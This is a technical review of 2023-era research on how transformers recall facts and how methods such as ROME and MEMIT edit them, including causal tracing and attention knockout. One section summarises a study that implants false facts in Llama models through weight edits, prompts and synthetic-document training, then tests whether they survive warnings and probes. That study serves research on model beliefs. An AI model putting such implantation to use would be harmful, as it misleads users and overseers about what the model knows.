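# Factual recall and model editing in language models: the research of 2023

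## How transformers store facts, and how MEMIT edits thousands at once

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. After training on enough text, it will complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", even though nobody gave it a table of facts. Researchers studying factual recall try to find where in the network that answer comes from. Researchers studying model editing look for ways to change the answer by altering the model's weights, the numbers set during training, without changing its other answers. The practical motive for editing is that facts go out of date and retraining a large model is expensive.

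In 2022 a group from MIT, Northeastern University and the Technion used a theory about where models store facts to edit single facts and, later that year, thousands at once with a method called MEMIT. In 2023 other groups tested that theory and traced the steps by which a model recalls a fact, and a group at Google DeepMind tried to explain recall neuron by neuron. The models these groups studied are small by today's standards.

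### What happens to a fact inside a transformer

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers: 48 in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, and 28 in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion. Each layer has two parts. Attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. An MLP layer (many papers call it a feed-forward layer) transforms the vector at one position without any access to the others. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. With h for the vector at one position, a for the attention output and m for the MLP output, layer l computes

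hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. After any layer, it is the token's original vector plus everything the layers have added so far.

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Michael Jordan, plays the sport, basketball). The prompt contains the subject and relation, and the model has to predict the object. Because a token can draw only on itself and the text before it, the last subject token, " Jordan" here, is the first position where the model has the whole name.

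An MLP layer consists of two matrices with a simple non-linear function f between them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading the pair as a memory:

output = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Each row of K is a key, and its product with the input x measures how well the two match. Each row of V is a value, which is added to the output in proportion to that match. To see what the keys respond to, the researchers picked 160 at random from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia and collected the 25 text snippets that activated each one most. Graduate students then looked for patterns in the snippets and found at least one for every key. Keys in lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as a snippet ending in "substitutes", and those in upper layers to topics, such as television shows.

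The evidence on values was weaker. Even in the upper layers, the token a value ranked highest matched the token that followed its key's most strongly activating snippet only about 3.5% of the time. That is far above chance (0.0004%) but too low for the layer to work like a lookup table. A typical input also activated hundreds of keys per layer, so an MLP's output blends many entries.

### Causal tracing and the one-fact edit

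A neuron's response to a pattern does not prove that the model's answer depends on that neuron. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) sought such proof in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* using causal tracing, which runs the same prompt three times.

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the experimenter saves every internal vector.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, and the probability of the right answer drops.
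3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but the experimenter puts one saved vector back at one layer and one token. Everything after it runs on as usual.

The indirect effect (IE) of the restored state is the probability it wins back:

IE = P(right object | noisy subject, one state restored) − P(right object | noisy subject)

On 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL recalled correctly, the right object had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% with noise. Restoring a single clean vector at the last subject token, at layer 15, recovered an average of 8.7 of the about 18.6 percentage points lost. Meng and colleagues then restored MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring one output at a time had almost no effect, so they restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers together. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points on average, compared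 with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, just before the answer, where a strong effect is unsurprising.

These are averages, and individual facts can behave differently. When the model recalls where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, "Mitsubishi" is the decisive token, and the last token of the name, "Electric", has little effect.

Meng and colleagues hypothesized from the traces that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall stored properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention later carries those properties to the end of the prompt. They tested this by trying to overwrite a fact in one such layer. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), edits layer 18 of GPT-2 XL because the MLP effect in the traces centres there.

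ROME treats the MLP's second matrix W as the store. The key k is the vector that W receives at the last subject token, and the value v is an output that makes the model name the new object. ROME looks for the new matrix Ŵ that disturbs the outputs for old keys least while satisfying Ŵk = v exactly. The solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here C is the matrix of old keys multiplied by its own transpose, which summarizes the directions those keys use. The added term is a column times a row, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name. After single edits to GPT-2 XL, the new object was more probable than the old one in essentially every case, and in 96.4% of rephrasings. Edits generalized best around layer 18, which Meng and colleagues took as confirming the traces. However, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) later found that tracing does not predict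 where an edit will succeed.

### Solving for all the facts together

ROME writes one fact at a time, and repeated edits interfere with one another. On GPT-J it did well up to 10 edits but was already getting worse at 32. The same group addressed this with MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues). They released the paper as a preprint in October 2022 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2023. MEMIT solves for the whole batch of new facts together and spreads the change over several layers.

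Take one layer first, and let W₀ be its second MLP matrix. The derivation assumes that training left W₀ storing a set of old associations with the smallest possible total squared error. Put the old keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K₀ and the old values as the columns of M₀. A least-squares solution always satisfies the so-called normal equation:

W₀K₀K₀ᵀ = M₀K₀ᵀ

Now add a batch of new associations, with keys K₁ and values M₁. MEMIT looks for a changed matrix W₀ + Δ that minimizes the old and the new errors together:

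‖(W₀ + Δ)K₀ − M₀‖² + ‖(W₀ + Δ)K₁ − M₁‖²

This is again a least-squares problem, so it has its own normal equation:

(W₀ + Δ)(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = M₀K₀ᵀ + M₁K₁ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from it removes the old values M₀:

Δ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = (M₁ − W₀K₁)K₁ᵀ

Write R = M₁ − W₀K₁ for the gap between the outputs we want and the outputs the old weights give for the new keys. Write C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ for the summary of the old keys. Then

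Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Because M₀ drops out, the method doesn't need a list of what the model memorized in training, which nobody has. C₀ depends only on keys, so it can be estimated from a sample. Meng and colleagues ran Wikipedia text through the model, averaged kkᵀ over 100,000 keys and multiplied the average by a constant λ, set to 15,000 for GPT-J. C₀ is a sum over old keys, so λ stands in for the number of old memories. Raising λ preserved more of the original model's behaviour but made the edits less successful. The overall score was highest when λ was around 10,000.

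The trade-off is easy to see if every matrix shrinks to a single number. Let W₀ = 1, the new key 2, the target output 6 and C₀ = 4. The old weight gives 1 × 2 = 2, so R = 4, and

Δ = (4 × 2) / (4 + 2 × 2) = 1

The new weight is 2 and the output is 4, only halfway from the old answer to the target. With C₀ = 0 there are no old facts to protect, so Δ = 8/4 = 2, the weight becomes 3, and the output is exactly 6. Protecting old facts therefore weakens the new one. Keys that are single numbers always interfere with each other, but the weakening can be much smaller in a real layer, where a key is a vector with thousands of entries and a new key may point in a direction that few old keys share.

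ROME would reach 6 in both cases, because its constraint is exact. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) showed that, within a single layer, this is the real difference between the two objectives. Both preserve the outputs for old keys while storing new ones, but ROME stores them with a hard constraint and MEMIT with a soft one. The two methods had the same overall score, 92.34, for single edits to one layer of GPT-J. The paper also derived a batch version of ROME, which performed much like MEMIT at up to 10,000 edits. This suggests that a good deal of MEMIT's advantage over ROME comes from solving for all the facts at once, and little of it from the soft constraint.

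### Finding the target and spreading it over six layers

The formula takes the new values M₁ as given. Computing them requires choosing which layers to edit. To do this, Meng and colleagues repeated causal tracing on GPT-J with 501 facts, once normally and once with the MLP layers at the last subject token frozen in their corrupted state. Freezing them made the largest difference in layers 3 to 8, so MEMIT edits those six layers.

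MEMIT next computes a target vector for each fact. It starts with h, the residual stream vector at the last subject token after layer 8, and searches for a vector δ such that replacing h with h + δ makes the model answer "baseball" instead of "basketball". It finds δ through 25 steps of gradient descent, each of which changes δ slightly to raise the probability of "baseball". It runs the prompt after several random snippets of text so that the result does not depend on one exact context. The model's weights stay fixed at this stage. A cap keeps δ shorter than three quarters of the length of h, and the target is the sum z = h + δ.

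MEMIT then writes to the layers from the bottom up. At layer l the desired MLP output is the current output plus a fraction of the remaining gap:

r = (z − h) / (8 − l + 1)

Here h is the current vector after layer 8. The fraction is 1/6 at layer 3, then 1/5, 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2, and layer 8 takes the whole remainder. If every write is exact, each layer closes one sixth of the original gap. For example, five sixths remain after layer 3, and layer 4 closes a fifth of that, which is one sixth of the original. In practice a soft least-squares write tends to fall short, as in the one-number example, and a change at layer 3 also alters what layers 4 to 8 compute. The algorithm therefore reruns the model after every write and measures the gap again, so that later layers can correct earlier errors. Any error left after the write at layer 8 stays uncorrected.

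In the original experiments, spreading edits across more of the critical layers improved efficacy, generalization and specificity, while editing late MLP layers or attention worked considerably worse. Gupta and colleagues found that a single layer could take batches of up to 4,096 facts in GPT-J, but only 1,024 in GPT-2 XL and 256 in Meta's Llama-2-7B. Beyond those sizes, spreading the edits helped GPT-J and GPT-2 XL but not Llama. They also remark that GPT-J is easier to edit than other models, so tests on it make editing look more effective than it is elsewhere.

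Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, are more critical. They inserted each layer's share of the change on its own and measured how much it raised the new object's probability. The last layer's share produced nearly the full increase, while the first layer's raised the probability by less than 0.1. This is partly expected, since the first layer's share is only a sixth of the vector and isn't meant to work alone. They got stronger evidence from a variant that edits only the first and last critical layers and computes a separate target for each. It improved the performance of MEMIT and three related methods by an average of 35.59% when they were applied to a series of batches.

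### Ten thousand false facts

The main test used CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that Meng and colleagues had built for ROME. Each record pairs a true fact with a false replacement. Testing false facts makes it harder to mistake something the model already half believed for a successful edit. One record concerns Percy Snow, an American football linebacker, whom the edit turns into a goaltender. Three measures follow from such a record:

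- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new object ("goaltender") a higher probability than the true one ("linebacker") on the prompt used for the edit.
- Generalization is the same share on rephrased prompts, some of which have an unrelated sentence in front.
- Specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects, here other linebackers, for which the true object is still the more probable of the two.

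The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a very low score on any one of them lowers it sharply. A separate fluency measure drops when the model's writing becomes repetitive. Meng and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J and compared MEMIT with ROME, with ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, and with MEND, which uses a second neural network to produce the weight changes.

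| GPT-J, 10,000 edits | Overall | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.4 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 67.6 | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 293.9 |
| MEND | 23.1 | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 618.4 |
| ROME | 50.3 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 589.6 |
| MEMIT | 85.8 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 619.9 |

The methods failed in very different ways, which the overall column does not show. Fine-tuning taught the model nearly all the new facts but badly damaged its ability to write, cutting fluency by more than half. MEND scored high on specificity because its edits had almost no effect on the model. ROME scored about 50 on all three measures, which is what choosing at random between the two objects would give.

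ROME was also at a disadvantage here because it had to make its 10,000 edits one at a time, while MEMIT made them in a single batch. MEMIT also does worse when it makes edits one at a time. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Llama 3 8B, MEMIT fails after about 2,000 successive edits, though one batch of 10,000 still works.

In the table, MEMIT is weakest on specificity, which fell almost ten points from 83.5 because some edits also changed facts about similar subjects. Efficacy compares only two words, so an edit can count as a success even when the model gives a third answer a higher probability. A stricter test used 10,000 true facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, and counted an edit only if the new object was the model's top prediction. MEMIT scored 96.7% on the original prompts and 89.7% on rephrasings.

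MEMIT also worked on GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to layers 6 to 10, the overall score was 82.0, with 97.2 for efficacy, 82.2 for generalization and 70.8 for specificity, which was 81.6 before editing. The GPT-J run was slow, taking about seven and a half hours. Most of that time was spent finding the 10,000 targets one by one, which could be done in parallel.

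Meng and colleagues name two main limits. First, facts are stored in one direction, so editing "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" does not change "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook," which needs a separate edit. Second, some relations are harder to edit than others. In a comparison of 27 relations with 300 edits each, every method had trouble changing the sport an athlete plays, as in the paper's opening example of a Michael Jordan who plays baseball. For this relation, MEMIT had to trade off generalization against specificity.

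## Whether locating a fact helps to edit it

ROME and MEMIT edit the layers that causal tracing identifies, on the assumption that a fact is easiest to change in the layer that stores it. In January 2023 Peter Hase and three colleagues at Google Research and the University of North Carolina tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found almost no support for it.

### Comparing fact by fact

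The evidence for the assumption was that, averaged over many facts, tracing effects and edit success were both high in the middle of the network. This could be because each fact is easiest to edit in the layer where it is stored, and most facts are stored in the middle. It could also be because the middle layers are good places to edit any fact, including facts that the model stores elsewhere. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to check whether edits in a single layer work better on the facts that trace strongly to that layer.

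Many facts do trace elsewhere. In GPT-J, a good number had their strongest effect in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the layers 4 to 9 that MEMIT edits. (Hase and colleagues count layers from 1, so these are the layers that MEMIT's own numbering calls 3 to 8.)

The experiment used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. Hase and colleagues edited each one with ROME at nine of the model's 28 layers and gave every edit a rewrite score:

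rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the new, false object. If an edit raises "Sweden" from 2% to 90% as the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid, the score is 0.88 / 0.98, or about 0.90. A score of 1 means the edit raised p to 100%. They compared this score with a tracing effect on a similar scale. The tracing effect is the share of the probability lost to noise that is recovered by restoring the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers.

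At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, edits worked very slightly worse on facts that traced more strongly to that layer (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

A second analysis pooled the edits from all layers and measured R², the share of the variation in scores that a set of predictors accounts for. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation, the tracing effect alone for 1.6%, and the two together for 94.8%.

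ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the 94.7% must reflect the gap between the last layer and the rest. This also left little variation for tracing to predict. Scores on rephrased prompts are a better test of tracing, because the choice of layer accounted for only 27.9% of their variation. Even then, adding the tracing effect raised that figure by just 2.4 percentage points.

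### Making the edit more like the trace

Causal tracing restores a fact rather than replacing it, so Hase and colleagues tried four other editing problems that resemble tracing more closely. They ran each with ROME, with MEMIT over five layers, and with fine-tuning of one layer or five. The last column shows the largest gain in R² from tracing among the four methods, in percentage points.

| Problem | Goal of the edit | Added by tracing |
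|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original) | Make "Sweden" more probable | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Bring back the answer the model gave when the subject was noisy | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain", the true answer, less probable | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more probable while the subject is noisy | 3.2 |

The erasure result is perhaps the most surprising, since knowing where a fact is stored should help with removing it. Fact forcing has little practical use, but it is almost the same task as causal tracing, except that it changes weights instead of restoring a vector. Even so, tracing added just 3.2 points to the 63.4% for the layer alone, and only with five-layer fine-tuning. With ROME, it added 0.3 points. Editing the same early-to-middle layer for every fact still worked better than choosing a layer from each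 fact's trace.

The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for the zsRE questions, and for a localization method that sets MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them. One possible explanation is that the model spreads each fact over many layers, so an edit at almost any layer hits part of it. To test this, Hase and colleagues picked out 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For ROME, tracing added only 0.2 points on these facts too.

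All the experiments used short English prompts and models of at most 6 billion weights, so larger models or other kinds of knowledge might behave differently. Hase and colleagues see causal tracing as separate from the problem of choosing where to edit, rather than as wrong. Tracing measures where the model's internal vectors carry information about the answer, while an editor needs to know where a weight change will have the desired effect. They credit tracing with drawing attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better on average. But if the two questions are separate, a successful edit is no evidence that the edited layer stored the fact, and many earlier papers had used edits as such evidence.

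### How an edit can work in the wrong layer

Hase and colleagues suggested that an edit can override the rest of the network. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong enough addition at one layer might outweigh what several others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They also saw a difficulty, which they left unresolved. Swapping the layers of a transformer badly damages it, so the point at which information enters the residual stream ought to matter.

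Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, proposed a more specific mechanism. An MLP layer expands its input into a longer hidden vector, then compresses that vector with its second matrix. Because of the compression, many directions in the hidden vector, which they call disconnected, have no effect on the layer's output. Other directions are dormant, meaning that they could change the model's answer but have the same value on the prompts being compared.

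Researchers often look for the direction that represents a fact by copying its value from one prompt into another and checking whether the answer changes. A small example shows how this can mislead. Suppose the hidden vector has only two numbers, the first disconnected and the second dormant. It is (2, 0) for "The Eiffel Tower is in" and (0, 0) for "The Colosseum is in". Copying the whole vector from the first prompt into the second changes only the disconnected number, so the output stays the same. Now copy only the part that lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. That part has length √2 in the first prompt and 0 in the second, so the result is

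(0, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1)

The dormant number is now 1, a value it had in neither prompt, and the model may answer "Paris". This makes the diagonal look like the place where the model keeps the landmark's city, although it only combines a number that differs between the prompts but doesn't affect the answer with the dormant number, which can affect the answer but wasn't being used by the model.

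Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to find such directions in real models. These directions changed the city a model gave for a landmark. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the disconnected part, and copying the entire hidden vector had almost no effect.

Makelov and colleagues then connected this to ROME. A rank-one edit adds a(bᵀx) to the layer's output, where x is the hidden vector, b is the direction the edit responds to, and a is the vector it adds. For edits to GPT-2 XL, they looked for a change along one direction of the hidden vector that would have the same effect without changing the weights. In layers 20 to 35, the two interventions were very similar. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, every rewrite score fell below 0.001.

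ROME therefore needs only a direction that identifies the subject and an output that later layers respond to. An MLP layer can supply both without helping to recall the fact, which would explain why edits succeed in so many layers. An edit can legitimately use a dormant pathway, since it is supposed to change the model, but its success doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited layer. The evidence is incomplete, because the close match begins just above layer 18, ROME's default in this model, and the tests did not check related facts that should change with the edited one.

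### Random locations and other kinds of model

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with a broader behaviour, truthfulness. They started with an existing method for Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. The method trains a linear probe on each head, selects the 16 heads whose probes best separate true answers from false ones, and shifts the outputs of those heads towards the true side. Shifting the outputs of 16 random heads in the same way had much less effect, which seems like good evidence that the selected heads have a special role in truthfulness.

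However, the method used the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the shifts, so a head with a poor probe also tended to get a poor edit. Wang and Veitch instead trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using an objective that favours truthful answers over untruthful ones. With these edits, 16 random heads often did as well as the 16 selected ones, and as well as aligning the full model. They also tried editing 24 heads one at a time, and five were each enough on their own, though none of the five had a high probe accuracy.

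This experiment steered a general behaviour through attention heads, so it doesn't directly test how MLP layers store facts. But it does show that a comparison with random locations provides little evidence of where a behaviour resides if those locations are given worse edits.

For newer models, the relation between tracing and editing varies. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, adapted MEMIT to masked diffusion models, which don't write from left to right. These models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, and each position can draw on text on both sides. Causal tracing still pointed to early and middle MLP layers at the last subject token. Park and Jo then edited every group of four neighbouring layers and compared the ranking by edit success with the ranking by tracing effect. The rank correlation, where 1 means perfect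 agreement, was 0.98 for LLaDA but only 0.33 for Dream, where edits kept working in later layers after the tracing effect had declined.

Even the 0.98 does not contradict Hase and colleagues. It compares averages over layers, and the traces and edits came from different sets of facts, so it cannot show whether an individual fact is easiest to edit where tracing locates it. For their main experiments, Park and Jo chose the layers by trying every four-layer group and keeping the best, rather than relying on tracing. The best token position for editing can also differ from the one where tracing peaks. In DiffuGPT, a smaller diffusion model, tracing peaked at the first subject token, but edits succeeded 91% of the time at the last subject token and 62% at the first.

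A good location was also not enough for longer answers. As the new answer grew from one token to four, the success rate fell from 92% to 27% in LLaDA, but only from 98% to 89% in Llama 3 8B, which writes left to right. Park and Jo traced the failure to optimizing each edit only for a completely blank answer, when LLaDA also has to continue from partly filled answers during generation. Including partly filled answers in the optimization, while editing the same layers, raised the four-token success rate to 73%.

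### What a successful edit changes

A high rewrite score shows that the model now gives the new answer to one prompt, but not what happens to the rest of the model, especially after many edits. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) tested this in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* by editing GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one fact after another.

With ROME, nearly every new edit succeeded at first, but edits increasingly affected similar subjects. The model also lost some of the earlier edits and slowly got worse at ordinary language tasks such as judging sentiment. Then a single "disabling edit" would make the model forget almost all the earlier edits and leave it unable to do the language tasks, and new edits would begin to fail. This could happen after as few as 100 edits or as many as 1,000. On average, disabling edits moved the layer's weights about 400 times as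 far as normal ones. Models edited with MEMIT also declined gradually and then suddenly.

These results cover two methods from 2022, tested on models that are now old. Newer methods are designed to protect existing knowledge better. AlphaEdit, published in 2025, keeps MEMIT's way of finding the target but restricts the weight change to directions orthogonal to the keys of preserved facts, so in principle the layer's outputs for those facts stay the same.

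*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examined whether such an edit gives the model something like real knowledge. It compared AlphaEdit with two other ways of implanting a false fact in Llama 3.3 70B. The first was prompting, using the most convincing of 20 system prompts. The second was training on 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other texts that a language model wrote as if the fact were true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web documents. The 24 false facts ranged from plausible recent events to an inverse cube law of gravity.

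Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth in three ways. Take the false claim that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F:

- Generality: does the model use the claim when the question is about something else, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget?
- Robustness: does it keep to the claim after a warning that its training included something false, or after four rounds of argument with another model?
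- Internal representation: does a linear probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classify the claim as true?

AlphaEdit did poorly overall. Prompting did well on generality, and the probes often classified the prompted claims as true, but the model tended to abandon them when challenged. Training on documents did well on all three measures, except with the most absurd claims. In 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment to remove abortion protections from the state constitution, and one test tried to implant the opposite result with all three methods. When warned that it had just been trained on something false, the document-trained model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The model edited with AlphaEdit gave the true result.

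Extra reasoning made little difference to the implanted facts. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on similar documents and let it reason for up to 1,200 tokens, but it changed its answer in at most 10% of cases. Contradictory evidence had more effect, and the document-trained models kept to the false fact much less often when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth.

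A stricter test used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, implanted with 20 false and 20 true facts, and probes trained specifically to tell true from false. The probes detected most of the false facts, but among those implanted through documents, they missed every one about events after the model's training cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. A probe can also detect a false fact from quirks of the synthetic text, so detection alone does not show that the model treats the fact as false.

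The comparison was hard for AlphaEdit, which edits single associations between a subject and an object. Each false fact was a story of several paragraphs, which Slocum and colleagues had to break into one-sentence edits. Short sentences lost their connection to the rest of the story. Longer ones made the key less precise, because the vector at the last subject token also carries information from the words before it. Making many differently worded edits for each claim didn't consistently improve the results. The document method needed about 20 million tokens of generated text per fact, costing around $80.

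## The three steps of recall found by Geva et al.

Researchers had used causal tracing to find where a model stores a fact. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how the model retrieves that fact to answer a prompt. They did so partly because Hase and colleagues had found, three months earlier, that a fact can be edited in layers other than those where causal tracing locates it. They studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 CounterFact prompts for each that the model completed correctly.

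One of their examples is "Beats Music is owned by", which the models complete with "Apple". In their account, this takes three steps:

1. In the early layers, MLP outputs add information about the company to the vector at the last subject token, " Music".
2. Attention heads carry information about the relation to the final token, " by".
3. In later layers, attention heads at the final token extract "Apple" from the subject's vector.

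The first two steps take place at different tokens, so they can overlap.

### Blocking attention between tokens

Since only attention moves information between tokens, Geva and colleagues tested the route by cutting particular attention connections, a method they call attention knockout. An attention head at token i gives each token j that it can see a score s and converts the scores into weights:

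wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

The head then takes information from each token in proportion to its weight. Setting a token's score to minus infinity makes its weight zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they still add up to 1. Information could still cross in a neighbouring layer, so the researchers blocked each connection in several layers at once (nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J) and repeated the test with this window at different depths in the network.

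Blocking the final token's attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60% in relative terms (for example, from 50% to 20%). Blocking its attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, cut the probability by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. In GPT-2 XL, the prediction usually stayed the same when the last subject token was the only part of the subject left unblocked. Blocking that token while leaving another part of the subject unblocked typically cut the probability by 50–100%.

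Some of this damage has little to do with facts, because blocking the first token of a prompt hurts these models whatever the token is. In "Beats Music is owned by", the first token is part of the subject. When Geva and colleagues left the first token unblocked, the largest subject effect shrank from 60% to 40%. In GPT-J, a steady 20% drop from blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 shrank to less than 5%. The relation and subject still had separate peaks, so the order of the steps does not depend on the first-token effect.

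### Filling the subject's vector

To see what the last subject token contains, Geva and colleagues converted its vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, using the same conversion that the model applies after its last layer. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark".

Geva et al. measured this with the attributes rate, the share of the 50 top-scoring tokens that also appear in a set of tokens related to the subject. To build each set, they retrieved up to 100 Wikipedia paragraphs that mention the subject and removed common words and short fragments, which left about 1,100 tokens. A token can be in the set just because it occurs in one of these paragraphs, so the rate measures association with the subject rather than knowledge of facts about it.

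At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, far above the other positions tested. Even the best of a name's initial token vectors averaged only 19.3% in GPT-2 XL and 28.6% in GPT-J.

The researchers then set the MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero in ten consecutive layers. Doing this in the early layers reduced the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL by about 88% on average, while removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. For Beats Music, one of the main contributions to the MLP output at layer 20 had "Apple" and "iPod" among its top tokens. Causal tracing had also pointed to MLP layers at the last subject token as important, but in these results more of the early layers contributed.

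*Too Late to Recall* (2025) describes how this step fails in LLaVA models, which add image input to an existing language model. The original model uses early MLP layers at the subject's tokens to recall facts, but the LLaVA version cannot use them this way when the subject is shown in an image. The weights in those layers are evidently not enough for recall unless the subject reaches the layers in a form they can use.

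### Extracting one answer

The vector at " Music" now carries many associations, only one of which answers the query. Geva and colleagues converted the output of each attention and MLP layer at the final token into vocabulary scores, and counted an extraction event whenever the top-scoring token matched the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2 XL, attention layers produced at least one extraction event for 68.2% of queries, and MLP layers did so for 31.3%. In GPT-J, the figures were 76.7% and 41%.

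Attention might only have been copying an answer that was already at the top of the subject's vector. But the answer's average rank in that vector was about 1,000, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000, so in many cases the heads must have done some selecting. (A few very poor ranks can raise such an average a lot, so it says little about the typical case.)

Extraction also depended on the earlier steps. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the share of queries with an extraction event from 68.2% to 30.2%, and blocking attention to the other tokens lowered it to 31.5%. Giving the heads an early version of the subject's vector, from before most of the enrichment, cut extraction by up to half. Early versions of the relation tokens' vectors reduced it less, which suggests that those vectors are ready for extraction after very few layers.

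### Facts in the weights of attention heads

An attention head also transforms what it carries, by multiplying each vector by a learned matrix W. Geva and colleagues translated this matrix into vocabulary terms:

G = E W Eᵀ

Here each row of E is a token's initial vector. The largest entries in the "iPod" row of G correspond to the tokens that the head promotes most when it attends to "iPod". For one head in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL, these tokens include "Apple".

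In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one attention head had the answer among its ten strongest outputs for one of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2 XL, 150 heads did this, mostly in layers 24 to 45.

Here the weights of the attention heads themselves connect subject and object, so attention does more than move an answer stored in the MLP layers. This complicates the claim that MLP layers alone store facts. ROME and MEMIT change only MLP weights and leave the connections in the heads in place.

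Some of the connections are loose associations rather than facts, though. One head links the "van" in "Philippus van Limborch" to "Amsterdam", which is a fair guess for many people with Dutch names. The percentages are also rough estimates, because the analysis applies W to initial token vectors, whereas a head in a running model receives enriched ones.

### Hidden routes and wrong answers

Reading internal vectors as vocabulary is approximate, especially in early layers, so part of the rise in the attributes rate could come from the vectors becoming easier to read rather than gaining information. Geva and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole trend, because the rate kept rising in the last few layers, where the reading is more accurate.

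Attention knockout can miss information that leaves the subject below the blocked layers and reaches the final token through a token in between. So although a large drop shows that a connection matters, the information may still be important when the drop is small.

The study also covered only correct answers. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, examined mistakes by LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They distinguished wrong answers that rest on a strong association with the subject, such as "Chicago" for Barack Obama's birthplace, from those that have little to do with it, such as a random city for an unknown person. They sorted the answers by blocking attention to the subject and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. A wrong answer counted as associated if this change was larger than the average for correct answers. Of LLaMA's 8,787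 wrong answers, 1,406 met this criterion.

The associated mistakes followed the same three steps as correct recall. The sorting method guaranteed some similarity in attention, but corrupting the vectors at the subject or at the final token also affected these mistakes and correct answers in similar ways. Methods for detecting false answers from internal vectors did poorly on these mistakes in LLaMA. Their AUROC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.48–0.69, compared with 0.86–0.93 for the other mistakes. The three steps therefore describe how a model recalls both true and false associations.

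### Adding up partial answers

In the account given by Geva and colleagues, the final token uses the relation to select the right attribute of the subject. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that much of the work in Pythia-2.8B, another open model, is less selective. The residual stream is a sum, and its conversion into word scores is nearly linear, so they could calculate how much each component adds to each word's score. They also split each head's contribution by the token it came from, and found four kinds of contribution at the final token:

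- Subject heads promote attributes of the subject, sometimes regardless of the question. One still promotes "basketball" when the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country.
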